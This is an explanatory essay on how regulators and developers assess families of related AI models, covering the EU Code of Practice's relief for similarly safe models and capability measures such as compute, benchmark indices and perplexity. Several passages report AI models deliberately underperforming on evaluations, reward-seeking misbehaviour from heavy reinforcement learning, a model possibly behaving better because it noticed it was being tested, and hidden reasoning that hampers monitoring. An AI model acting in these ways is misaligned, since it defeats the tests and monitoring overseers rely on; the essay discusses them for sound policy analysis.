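A thorough assessment takes a lot of work. OpenAI recruited 19 scientists with doctorates to provide a human baseline for one biology test and 12 for another. It also runs each model 16 times on every hacking exercise. Doing this for dozens of near-identical versions might take staff away from studying the few models most likely to be dangerous.

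But much of that expense comes from creating a test, which the developer can then reuse. OpenAI, for example, compared GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex with the same human baselines. Running an existing automated test on one more version is fairly cheap, and developers can use cheap tests to decide which versions need expensive ones. Anthropic did this under its 2025 policy, using a preliminary assessment to determine whether a model needed a comprehensive one.

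It is also hard to know what a skipped assessment would have revealed. If a model differs from a tested one only in name or price, the assessment would probably have revealed nothing new. If the developer has trained a version further on security, as with Code, the assessment could produce the most important result in the family. The cost argument therefore supports shortening reports on similar models, but not leaving a specialised model untested. The registry's fourth dimension already depends on capability scores for new versions, so the rule can save developers a good deal of paperwork but should still require some testing.

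### Upper bounds and descriptions

A regulator can use the top member's results to limit how dangerous the other members could be, or to tell readers what those members are like. Using the results as an upper bound requires only that, on the relevant test,

top member's score ≥ every other member's score

The others can be far below the top without weakening the conclusion. To use the results as a description, a regulator needs the members to be close together:

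|top member's score − other member's score| ≤ the error a reader can accept

The most capable model has to represent the family on every property in the report, which may include the languages a model handles, how often it refuses requests and which safeguards it has. Models have no clear ranking on many of these properties. A model that refuses more requests may be safer for some users and less useful to others.

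Large's cyberattack score is a valid upper bound for Small's, but it is 40 points higher than Small's actual score. Overestimating a model's abilities does little harm if officials want to rule out danger, but it could do a lot of harm if a hospital or bank relied on Large's accuracy figures when buying Small.

When Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Flash, it used Gemini 3 Pro's results as an upper bound for Flash and referred readers to Pro's model card for Flash's training data, known limitations and acceptable uses. But it separately tested whether Flash followed the company's content rules, and compared the results with those of an older Flash model. That was sensible, because being less capable than Pro does not make a model better at following content rules.

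A later release shows how behaviour can change even when dangerous capabilities hardly do. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) relies on the company's assessment of Gemini 3.7 Flash because the new model had no "material increases in performance" in the domains that the company's safety framework covers. It gives no figure for what counts as material. On an automated test of content safety in several languages, the new model scored 5.4 percentage points worse than its predecessor. The company's reviewers found that the failures in its automated safety tests were overwhelmingly false alarms or not serious. Even so, a reader with only the older model's results would have had too favourable a picture of the newer one in languages other than English.

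Some uses of a registry require only an upper bound on a family's abilities, such as deciding whether any member might need stronger security, but others require a description of the individual model. McKernon and colleagues suggest linking the registry to an incident database so that officials can match each incident to a model. If the developer had registered Code only by name, an official who looked it up after a cyberattack would find Large's score of 60%, which is neither an upper bound on Code's ability nor a good description of it.

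## Sparing a model by comparing it with one already assessed

Under the registry proposal, a new version needs only a short entry unless it clearly outperforms the rest of its family. The European Union's AI Act instead applies the full set of duties by default to every model in its most advanced category. A developer that wants relief for one model has to show that it is no riskier than another whose risks are already considered acceptable.

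*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out the terms of this comparison. It is part of the EU's Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. Companies sign the code voluntarily and can then use it to show that they comply with the Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

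The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been responsible for enforcing the Act's rules on them since 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The safety chapter appears unchanged. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study from October, still uses the original wording, at least for the part on who in a company is responsible for risk.

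### Safe reference models

A developer makes the comparison for one risk at a time. It has to consider at least four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. A model may count as a safe reference model for one of these risks if it meets three conditions:

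1. It was on the market before 10 July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received the report.
2. The developer can see enough of its design, capabilities, propensities and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risk is unacceptable.

In the full assessment, the developer identifies the risks, works out how each harm might happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then checks the result against limits it has already set, leaving a safety margin. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards and repeat the steps. The developer makes the final judgment. It must send the report to the AI Office but does not need the office's approval.

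A developer can skip all of this for older models, even though some were fairly dangerous by the standards of the time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that Anthropic had decided as a precaution that the model might have reached the company's danger threshold for biological weapons. Anthropic added protections, so the remaining risk may well have been acceptable. But the release date alone satisfies the first item on the list, and the only remaining safeguard is the rule about other reasonable grounds for concern.

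The allowance should matter less each year, because a new model qualifies only if it doesn't score materially higher than its reference, and most new flagship models will easily outscore any model from early 2025. The allowance will remain useful for small models.

Samwald and colleagues presume that a developer knows enough about its own models to make the comparison. They presume the same for another company's model only if the developer has everything it would need to assess that model fully, including the weights. A reference model can therefore come from outside the family. Downloading a competitor's open weights would not normally be enough, though, because the training data and methods usually stay secret.

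It is less clear whether a model that has received relief can serve as the reference for the next one. If it can, a developer could compare each release with the one before, and small gains could add up over several releases, as they could under the registry's 20% margin. The wording seems to prevent this. A reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and a model that loses its relief must complete the parts it skipped, which implies that a model with relief has not completed the full assessment. But Samwald and colleagues do not explicitly rule out such chains, and a developer could argue that an assessment still counts as complete if the developer had permission to skip a step.

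### What the new model has to show

A similarly safe or safer model is one that earns relief by comparison with a safe reference model. For the risk in question, the developer has to establish three things:

1. It does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about.
2. The model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks, which are tests that are quick to run, are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error.
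3. It knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to suspect one.

The differences that matter include those in design, capabilities, propensities, safeguards and affordances. An affordance is a feature of a model's setting, such as access to tools, that affects what the model can do or what people can do with it. Samwald and colleagues include among these features how a developer releases a model and how easily someone could remove its protections.

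The comparison of scores needs some tolerance for error because the new model must score no higher than its reference on every benchmark. Suppose two equally capable models take ten tests, with independent random errors and no ties. The new model has a one-in-two chance of scoring lower on each test, so without any tolerance its chance of passing all ten is (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand. Developers may also disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.

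The chapter's safety margin pulls in the other direction. Developers have to allow for measurement errors and gaps in their knowledge by leaving a "sufficiently wide" margin, but Samwald and colleagues don't give a figure. One conventional choice is two standard errors of the difference between the scores. If two models score p and q on a test with n questions, and their errors are independent, the margin is:

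margin = 2 × √[p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n]

Medium scores 45% on the cyberattack test and Large scores 60%. With 200 questions, the margin is about 10 percentage points, so Medium's 15-point gap is wide enough. A model that scored 55% would be too close to Large to pass, but if the test had 1,000 questions, the margin would shrink to 4.4 points and that model would pass. A developer that wants relief for a model only slightly weaker than its reference therefore has a reason to test more thoroughly.

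This calculation accounts only for chance in which questions are on the test. Testers may also fail to bring out everything a model can do, which is a larger problem. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public account of how it meets the EU and Californian rules, treats the result of one round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. Comparing two lower bounds does not establish which model is more capable. If testers have spent months learning to get good results from Large and only an afternoon on Medium, Medium may score lower partly because they have had less practice with it.

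A model will score too low if it refuses questions or underperforms for some other reason. If this happens with the reference model, the developer may have to fully assess a new model that should have been spared, whereas an artificially low score for the new model may spare it when it should be fully assessed. The benchmarks have to meet the chapter's standards for evaluations, which require developers to work to draw out a model's full abilities and to reduce the chance that it deliberately underperforms. It would make sense to put most of that effort into the new model.

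The requirement about known differences has a similar weakness, because a developer that has looked hard for changes in a model's behaviour is more likely to know of one than a developer that hasn't. Samwald and colleagues limit the advantage of not looking by requiring the developer to identify the model's risks first and to count differences whose effects it could reasonably foresee. The AI Office may still have trouble proving that a developer should have foreseen something it never tested for.

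### When the reference model loses its status

Suppose someone finds a prompting method that makes Large much better at cyberattacks, and the developer can no longer call the risk acceptable. If Medium's relief depended on Large, the developer has six months to find another safe reference model for Medium or apply all the chapter's requirements to it. Medium can stay on sale in the meantime, unless its own risk has become unacceptable. If ten models relied on Large, all ten would need new comparisons or further assessment at the same time.

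A developer must update a model's report within a reasonable time if its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold up. A serious incident involving a "similar model" can undermine those reasons, and the chapter's definition of that term can include the reference model. A major attack using Large could therefore force the developer to revisit Medium's report well before the six months are over, even if nobody has misused Medium.

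### What the relief covers

Relief covers outside scrutiny and publication much more than the developer's own work:

| Duty | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|
| Independent outside evaluators test the model during the full assessment | Not required for that risk |
| Outside evaluators get free access after release | Not required for that risk |
| The developer updates the report every six months, if the model is among its most capable | Not required if the model qualifies on every identified risk |
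| The developer publishes a summary of the report where safety requires it | Not required |
| The developer identifies risks, runs its own evaluations and decides whether the risks are acceptable | Still required |
| The developer reports to the AI Office by the time of release | Still required, with a justification of the comparison |
| The developer maintains safeguards, monitors the model and reports serious incidents | Still required |

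Without relief, the developer has to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the version on the market that is most capable with respect to the risk in question, along with its reasoning text if that is available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Outside testing also takes time, and Samwald and colleagues suggest that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

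Siméon Campos, founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, describes a broader reduction in work in *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025). His example is a developer releasing Claude models in three sizes: Opus (the largest), Sonnet and Haiku. If the developer can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, most of the work will go into Opus and very little will be needed specifically for the others. Under METR's example framework, a template for companies, a developer can also run lighter evaluations, monitor less and simplify its reports.

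These descriptions match the rule's purpose but exempt developers from more than its wording does. Samwald and colleagues explicitly waive outside evaluations but not the developer's own, and they don't exempt a similarly safe model from having a report. Their general principle that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk does, however, support lighter testing and less detailed reports. METR cautions that its template may not fully comply with the Code of Practice. A developer that relied on Campos's summary alone could underestimate how much it still has to do for Sonnet and Haiku.

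Monitoring after release is a useful check on a developer's decision to spare a model based on a few quick tests. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the AI Office told signatories at a July meeting that information about how people use a model can complement tests run before release. A small, cheap model may have far more users than the reference model, so monitoring could reveal problems that the original comparison missed.

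### Most capable models, joint reports and stolen weights

The chapter has a separate rule for a company's most capable models. The developer must send the AI Office an updated report on each of them at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report, or if a more capable model will supersede it within a month. As the table above shows, it can also skip the update if the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer on every risk.

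Samwald and colleagues do not say how many models count as a company's "most capable" or which dimension to rank them by. In the example family, Large is the obvious choice on size and compute, but Code is better at cyberattacks. Updating the reports on both would be safest.

A developer may write one report for several models if readers couldn't understand the risk assessment of one without the others. This could apply to Large and Medium if the case for Medium depended on Large's results. A shared name or release date isn't enough, and the developer still has to assess each model. The developer can also refer to information the AI Office already has instead of repeating it.

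Fine-tuned versions such as Code, which the EU treats as the same model as Medium, are easier to combine. Samwald and colleagues let one model include many versions with different training, tools or safeguards, but the report has to describe how the versions offered differ in risk. But for comparisons with a reference model, "model" means a single version, so the developer can't use Medium's 45% on the cyberattack test to obtain relief for Code.

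The chapter also exempts some models from its security requirements, which make developers protect a model's weights from theft. A model is exempt if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. Suppose a competitor publishes the weights of a model that scores 50% on the cyberattack test and beats Medium at everything else. The developer no longer has to protect Medium's weights under the chapter, because a thief could get a better model for free. The developer still has to protect the weights of Large and Code.

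The open model doesn't have to be a safe reference model, or even safe, so a single reckless release could remove the security duty for every weaker closed model in the industry. That is reasonable if the only concern is what a thief would gain, since the open model already makes that harm possible. But the exemption is hard to apply when each model is better than the other at something, and Samwald and colleagues don't explain what "inferior" means in that case.

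### The example family, risk by risk

Suppose Large has completed the full assessment and its risks are acceptable, partly because the developer monitors users and keeps the weights private. Suppose also that Large scores 55% on a biology test, Medium 42%, Code 41% and Small 18%. Small took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, so assume that the European Commission has designated it as a model with systemic risk. With Large as the reference, the likely results are:

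| Risk | Medium | Code | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Probably qualifies | Fails | Doubtful, because of its open weights |
| Biological weapons | Probably qualifies | May qualify | Doubtful, because of its open weights |
| Loss of control | Depends on its propensities | Doubtful | Depends on its propensities and use |
| Harmful manipulation | Depends on suitable tests | Depends on suitable tests | Doubtful, because of its open weights |

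**Medium** has lower scores than Large and similar access conditions. If it also has the same safeguards, the developer has a good case for sparing it a full assessment for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The case is weaker for loss of control, because a less capable model may be more inclined to ignore instructions or get around restrictions, so the developer would have to compare propensities as well as scores. For harmful manipulation, there may be no good lightweight benchmark on which to compare the two models. OpenAI describes its work on assessing this risk as being at an early stage in its framework, and thinks that monitoring after release may often be more useful than testing beforehand.

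Code scores 75% on cyberattacks to Large's 60%, which is much more than a minor increase, so the developer must arrange an outside evaluation of Code's cyberattack capabilities. Code may still get relief for biological weapons if the security training hasn't weakened its refusals or given it other abilities that would help someone build a weapon. Relief for loss of control is doubtful, whatever Code scores on a general test of autonomy, because its training also included a lot of work on breaking into computer systems, which might make it better at escaping human control.

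Treating risks separately lets the developer pay outside cybersecurity experts for Code without also hiring biologists to repeat work they have done for Large. Code would still need the six-monthly updates if it ranked among the company's most capable models, because it doesn't qualify on every risk.

**Small** has the lowest scores but probably the weakest case for relief, because anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. The differences a developer must consider include release strategy and whether protections can be removed. Misuse on a private machine could also count as a materially different way for the harm to occur.

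The answer depends on why Large was acceptable. If the developer had shown that Large was too weak to help with a serious biological attack even without safeguards, Small's open weights would matter much less, because Small is even weaker. If Large was acceptable only because of monitoring and access limits, its assessment offers little reassurance about Small. An earlier open-weight model might be a better reference if Small didn't score higher and the developer knew enough about the older model.

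A model with acceptable risks can serve as the reference only for models that are no more capable than it is, so developers have an incentive to assess their most capable models first. They can also choose a different reference for each risk. If Code passed a full assessment for cyberattacks, it could become the reference for later models that scored up to 75%, as long as they had comparable safeguards. Because one high-scoring reference can spare many later models a full assessment, the AI Office has good reason to look closely at how the developer decided that the reference's risks were acceptable.

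### How companies treat smaller models

Before the EU's rules, developers decided for themselves when a smaller model needed a report. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, in three sizes, without a system card, the document that usually describes a model's safety tests. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get a separate card. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told TechCrunch that system cards were the industry's main tool for transparency about safety testing. When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May, Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, argued that the model did not surpass o3, another OpenAI model, in intelligence or introduce new ways of interacting with a model.

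Heidecke's argument is close to the one the EU now accepts, but much less specific. If OpenAI wanted relief for a similar model today, it would have to compare the two models on each risk, with benchmark scores, and justify the result in a report to the AI Office. But the rule might not have settled Adler's complaint, because, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes, developers don't have to publish a summary for a similarly safe or safer model. GPT-4.1 was on the market before July 2025, so it could itself be a safe reference model if it belongs to the Act's most advanced category and meets the other conditions.

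Reports on large models have also come late. Campos complained in 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 long before publishing its system card, which left outsiders unsure whether the company had run its tests in time.

Google DeepMind comes closest to the EU's approach, since it used related models' results to judge the dangerous capabilities of Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Under the EU chapter, Google would have to support its general statement that Gemini 3 Flash was less capable than Pro by comparing the two models separately for each risk. It may have done so in documents it hasn't published.

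OpenAI tested its specialised coding models, GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex, separately and used results from related models mainly for comparison. The example of Code suggests that this was the better choice for models with extra training in a potentially dangerous skill.

Anthropic also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model it released in October 2025, for its ability to help with weapons. It concluded that the risk was limited and released Haiku under a lower level of protection than the larger Sonnet 4.5. A comparison with Sonnet could have shown at most that Haiku was no more dangerous, so Anthropic needed Haiku's own results to justify the lower level. Separate testing can therefore benefit a developer as well as the public.

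Companies also differ over what prompts a new assessment. OpenAI's framework ties testing to release rather than to a minimum gain in capability. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests before release to see whether it may have reached a higher risk tier. OpenAI then considers other evidence, such as human experts' attempts to misuse the model and OpenAI's experience with models already in use.

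Anthropic asks whether a model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and Google DeepMind asked much the same about Gemini 3.8 Flash, but neither company gives a numerical threshold. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy applies the same idea in its recommendations for the whole industry, under which a developer might provide one analysis for a broad category of models instead of a new one for each release.

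METR's template is more specific. Its examples include a light round of tests at each doubling of effective compute, after each stage of further training, and before a model gets new tools. The last two would cover a version like Code, even though its extra training added only a sixth to Medium's compute. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), three of twelve company policies, those of Cohere, NVIDIA and xAI, had no rules on the timing or frequency of evaluations as of December 2025. Cohere has signed the Code of Practice and xAI its safety chapter, so both have agreed to assess any model in the Act's most advanced category before release, even if it is no more capable than the last one.

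## Which dimensions of capability to measure

The registry proposal and the EU's Code of Practice both require someone to rank models by capability, and the ranking depends on what they measure. Developers know inputs such as parameters, training data and compute early, but these are only loosely related to what a model can do. Test scores are much closer to what regulators care about, but they are not available until training ends. Perplexity, which OpenAI proposed in November 2026 as a shared measure for the industry, becomes available partway through training.

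| Dimension | What it measures | When the developer knows it | How a developer could lower the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Size of the network | Before training | Use fewer parameters on each token |
| Training data | Tokens processed in training | Roughly, before training | Train on fewer, better tokens |
| Training compute | Arithmetic done in training | Roughly, before training | Leave stages out of the count, or rely on more computing at the time of use |
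| Perplexity | How well the pretrained model predicts text | Before reinforcement learning | Change how pretraining ends, or how the text is divided into tokens |
| General capability index | Overall standing across many benchmarks | After training | Test the model at a weak setting |
| Dangerous-capability test | Skill at one kind of harmful task | After training | Let the model refuse, or skip the test |

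### Parameters, data and compute

A developer fixes the number of parameters before training starts, and anyone who has the weights can count them. But total and active parameters can rank models differently. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has nearly four times as many total parameters as Llama 4 Scout, but both have the same number of active parameters, the ones used to process each token. The registry proposal's size threshold uses the active count, so a developer could keep enlarging a model without getting any closer to the threshold, as long as the number of parameters used per token didn't increase. Neither count reflects better training methods, which is how Gemini 3 Flash could outperform the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

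The amount of training data is probably the weakest of the three measures. Repeating text raises the token count, but the model learns less from each repetition. Filtering out bad text often improves the model even though it lowers the count. RoBERTa-Large trained on almost seven times as many tokens as the largest GPT-3 model, but it needed fine-tuning for each new task, while GPT-3 could attempt a wide range of tasks from a few examples in the prompt.

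The case for training compute is stronger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is hard to cheat on, because a developer that cuts it will generally get a less capable model. Cloud companies can also verify how much compute a developer used without learning its secrets. An Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 floating-point operations (FLOP), so a run of 10^26 FLOP would take roughly 530,000 such chips a week, which is hard to hide from whoever owns them. The paper recommends using compute only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer examination, and using capability tests to decide what protections a model needs.

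Even as a filter, compute now misranks some important models. It would rank the few models thought to have passed 10^26 FLOP by mid-2025 above newer Claude models that used less compute but are more capable. Kaplan expects this mismatch to continue. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP. It would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments and generating training data.

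Regulators must also decide which stages of training to count toward a model's compute. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pretraining. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of, and developers repeat it so often that measuring it each time would be impractical. But Heim and Koessler also cited estimates that improvements made after pretraining could be worth a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. By those estimates, a model pretrained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could perform like an unimproved model pretrained with 10^26 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

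This was a reasonable position in 2024, when most of the gains came from bigger pretraining runs. By early 2025, Caputo was warning in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that governments were about to write that assumption into law just as companies turned to other methods. California's law does count the compute used for reinforcement learning, which makes the total more complete, but a FLOP used for reinforcement learning may not add the same amount of capability as one used for pretraining.

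### Extra computing at the time of use

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how a model can become more capable after training by reasoning for longer, trying a problem many times, or running inside software that gives it tools and memory. The training-compute rules that Ansari surveyed, including the EU's, attach no duties to any of these methods. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 FLOP of training in a model that uses more compute when answering.

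Repeated attempts can even reverse a ranking. If a model has a chance p of solving a task on each try, and the tries are independent, then

chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A steady model might always solve the same 60% of the tasks on a hacking test, while an erratic one has a 40% chance of solving each task on any try. The steady model scores higher on a single try, but with ten tries per task it still solves 60%, while the erratic one solves about 99%. An attacker who can easily tell whether a break-in has worked would prefer the erratic model. Real models fall between these extremes, and a single-try score does not show where.

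A regulator looking for danger wants to know the most that a model can do, and should probably allow several attempts at each task. A hospital or bank, by contrast, needs the right answer every time. A model that answers a question correctly 97% of the time has only about an 86% chance (0.97^5) of being right five times in a row, if its tries are independent. A report meant for customers should therefore also show how consistently the model gets the same question right.

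### Tests and general indices

Tests of dangerous capabilities come closest to measuring what the law is meant to prevent. Their main drawback is that the results depend on how the tester runs them. A model that refuses many questions, as GPT-5.2-Thinking did on a biology test, will look less capable than it is. A developer that wants a low score could get one in many ways, some of which, such as rushing the tests, would be hard to distinguish from carelessness.

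Benchmarks also become less informative as scores approach the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI traces scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge published in 2020, from 43.9% for GPT-3 to 86.4% for GPT-4, 88.7% for GPT-4o and 90.2% for GPT-4.1. Because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Near that limit, a difference of a point or two is weak evidence that one model is more capable than another.

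A general capability index gets around this by combining many benchmarks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial summary, explains that it uses item response theory, a method that places test-takers and tests on the same scale. In its standard form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (c − d)))

where c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The statistician estimates all these numbers together from a large table of results. Models don't have to take every test, and a new, harder benchmark can replace one that has worn out.

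The index distinguishes generations of models well, but rival models less well. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5 (interval 159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.7 (interval 159.0 to 164.9). A law that treated the higher scorer as "the most capable" would rely on a gap of less than one point when each interval is about six points wide.

Percentage margins make little sense on this scale because its zero point is arbitrary. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023. A registry that required another full report only after a 20% improvement would not have received one until a model scored about 151.

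The result also depends on who calculates it. Anthropic uses its own version, the AECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to *Epoch AI*, another unofficial summary, AECI scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Claude Fable 5, for example, scores 169.9 on the AECI, more than seven points above its public score. Scores also depend on the settings used in testing. In the comparison that 机器之心 reported, Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 176.4, but Anthropic had tested Claude at its best internal setting and OpenAI's model only at a public one. A threshold based on an index would need to specify the version, the settings and the tester.

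### Perplexity and the argument over a shared limit

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a passage of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(probability the model gave to each correct token)

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Suppose a model reads four tokens and gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its log-perplexity is about 1.04 and its perplexity about 2.8, so on average it was as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity the loss, or pretraining loss when they measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

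In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist argues for using perplexity as a common measure of capability (Pachocki, 2026). In Pachocki's view, modern AI consists mostly of training a very good predictor of text, and the many other techniques make use of the intelligence this produces. Perplexity summarises a broad range of abilities in one number and stays informative for longer than a benchmark. It may also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

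In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki also suggests that developers promise not to cross limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. He expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's data. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as hoping the whole field can agree to common limits.

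OpenAI may already be close to that range. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the 13 models whose figures OpenAI had published. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. 机器之心 gives 0.732 for OpenAI's unreleased November model. At the recent pace, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after that model. This is a crude extrapolation from a short trend, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement, since OpenAI used a fairly small amount of test text.

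Comparing companies is harder, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, the first model's log-perplexity is 1.2 and the second's is 0.8. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would correct for this, but the companies would still have to agree on the text. OpenAI measures loss on its own code and Anthropic on its own data, so only the shapes of the two curves are currently comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

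Mowshowitz thinks this is acceptable at first, because the comparison that matters most is between models in the same family. But perplexity can't rank the members of a family built from one pretraining run, because they share the same pretraining loss, whatever the developer does to them afterwards. If officials group models by descent, as the EU does, the models they most need to tell apart could all have the same score.

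Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on 4 December and welcomed OpenAI's openness, but objected to basing a limit on pretraining loss. The clearest evidence came from OpenAI's models. The scores in the last column are from Anthropic's version of the capability index, as 机器之心 reported them.

| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | AECI score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
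| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Large-scale reinforcement learning raised the score by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 and barely changed the loss. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise all had a loss of about 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity on OpenAI's chart, although they are almost three years apart.

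According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities, not an upper bound. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rule out danger across a model family with one measurement, because that requires an upper bound.

Capping perplexity might still help slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that when perplexity stays the same, the ECI scores of open-weight reasoning models rise 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would apply so directly, because a company under a cap would put much more effort into improving everything the cap didn't restrict.

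Kaplan also thinks a loss limit would be easy to game. 机器之心 lists methods such as changing how training step size shrinks towards the end of pretraining, adding other training goals, or measuring loss on text in an unfamiliar format. Each can make the loss look worse without making the finished model worse, and customers don't pay for low pretraining loss. A developer would have to sell a worse product to get a low score on a general index, or misreport its results, which auditors have a better chance of catching.

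Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining could make models less safe. It could push companies towards smaller pretrained models with much heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. Anthropic audited four models that had gone through the same training after pretraining and scored each for misaligned behaviour, with lower scores being better. Scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, through 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5 and 2.79 for Opus 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, and the evidence is thin because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better only during the audit. Stronger pretrained models can also do more reasoning that never appears in their written working, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts that risk but considers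 the risk from heavier reinforcement learning greater.

The two companies' positions are closer than the argument suggests, since Pachocki's limits would include other measurements and Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. Kaplan would add a capability index measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. OpenAI and Anthropic both designed these proposals to slow the frontier as a whole, but Kaplan's figures strongly support measuring the finished model when choosing between members of a family.

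### Whether one number is enough

A regulator using one general score would capture most of the variation in benchmark scores but could misjudge how a model performs on individual benchmarks. The leading factor in Zhu's study accounted for 79.4% of the variation. The square root of the remaining 20.6% is about 0.45, so on a typical benchmark a model's score can easily be almost half a standard deviation above or below what its general ability would predict.

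Variation that general ability doesn't explain matters more within a single family. If the standard deviation of general ability in a family were half that among Zhu's models, and particular strengths varied just as much, the variance due to general ability would fall from 79.4 to about 19.9, while the remaining variance would stay at 20.6. A single factor would then account for only 49% of the variation. These figures are illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured this for a real family. But they suggest that a single score is less useful for choosing which model in a family to assess than industry-wide correlations imply.

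Cyberattacks and biology are an exception. GPT-5.2-Codex was OpenAI's best deployed model at cyberattacks but only about level with GPT-5.2-Thinking on a biology test. An official with only a general score could not have predicted which of the two skills had improved.

One response is the dual trigger that *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes for deciding which models belong in the EU AI Act's most advanced category. Officials would consider both a model's general capabilities and its results on safety benchmarks, which test directly for harmful outputs and behaviour. The study is in the same Joint Research Centre collection of outside work as that of Pacchiardi and colleagues. Companion studies add a third criterion, how many people the model reaches.

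Vanschoren argues that a very capable model isn't necessarily high-risk, and that a model below the frontier may still comply with a request to help with a cyberattack and be able to do it. To limit the cost, Vanschoren would run the expensive safety tests only on models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk fields.

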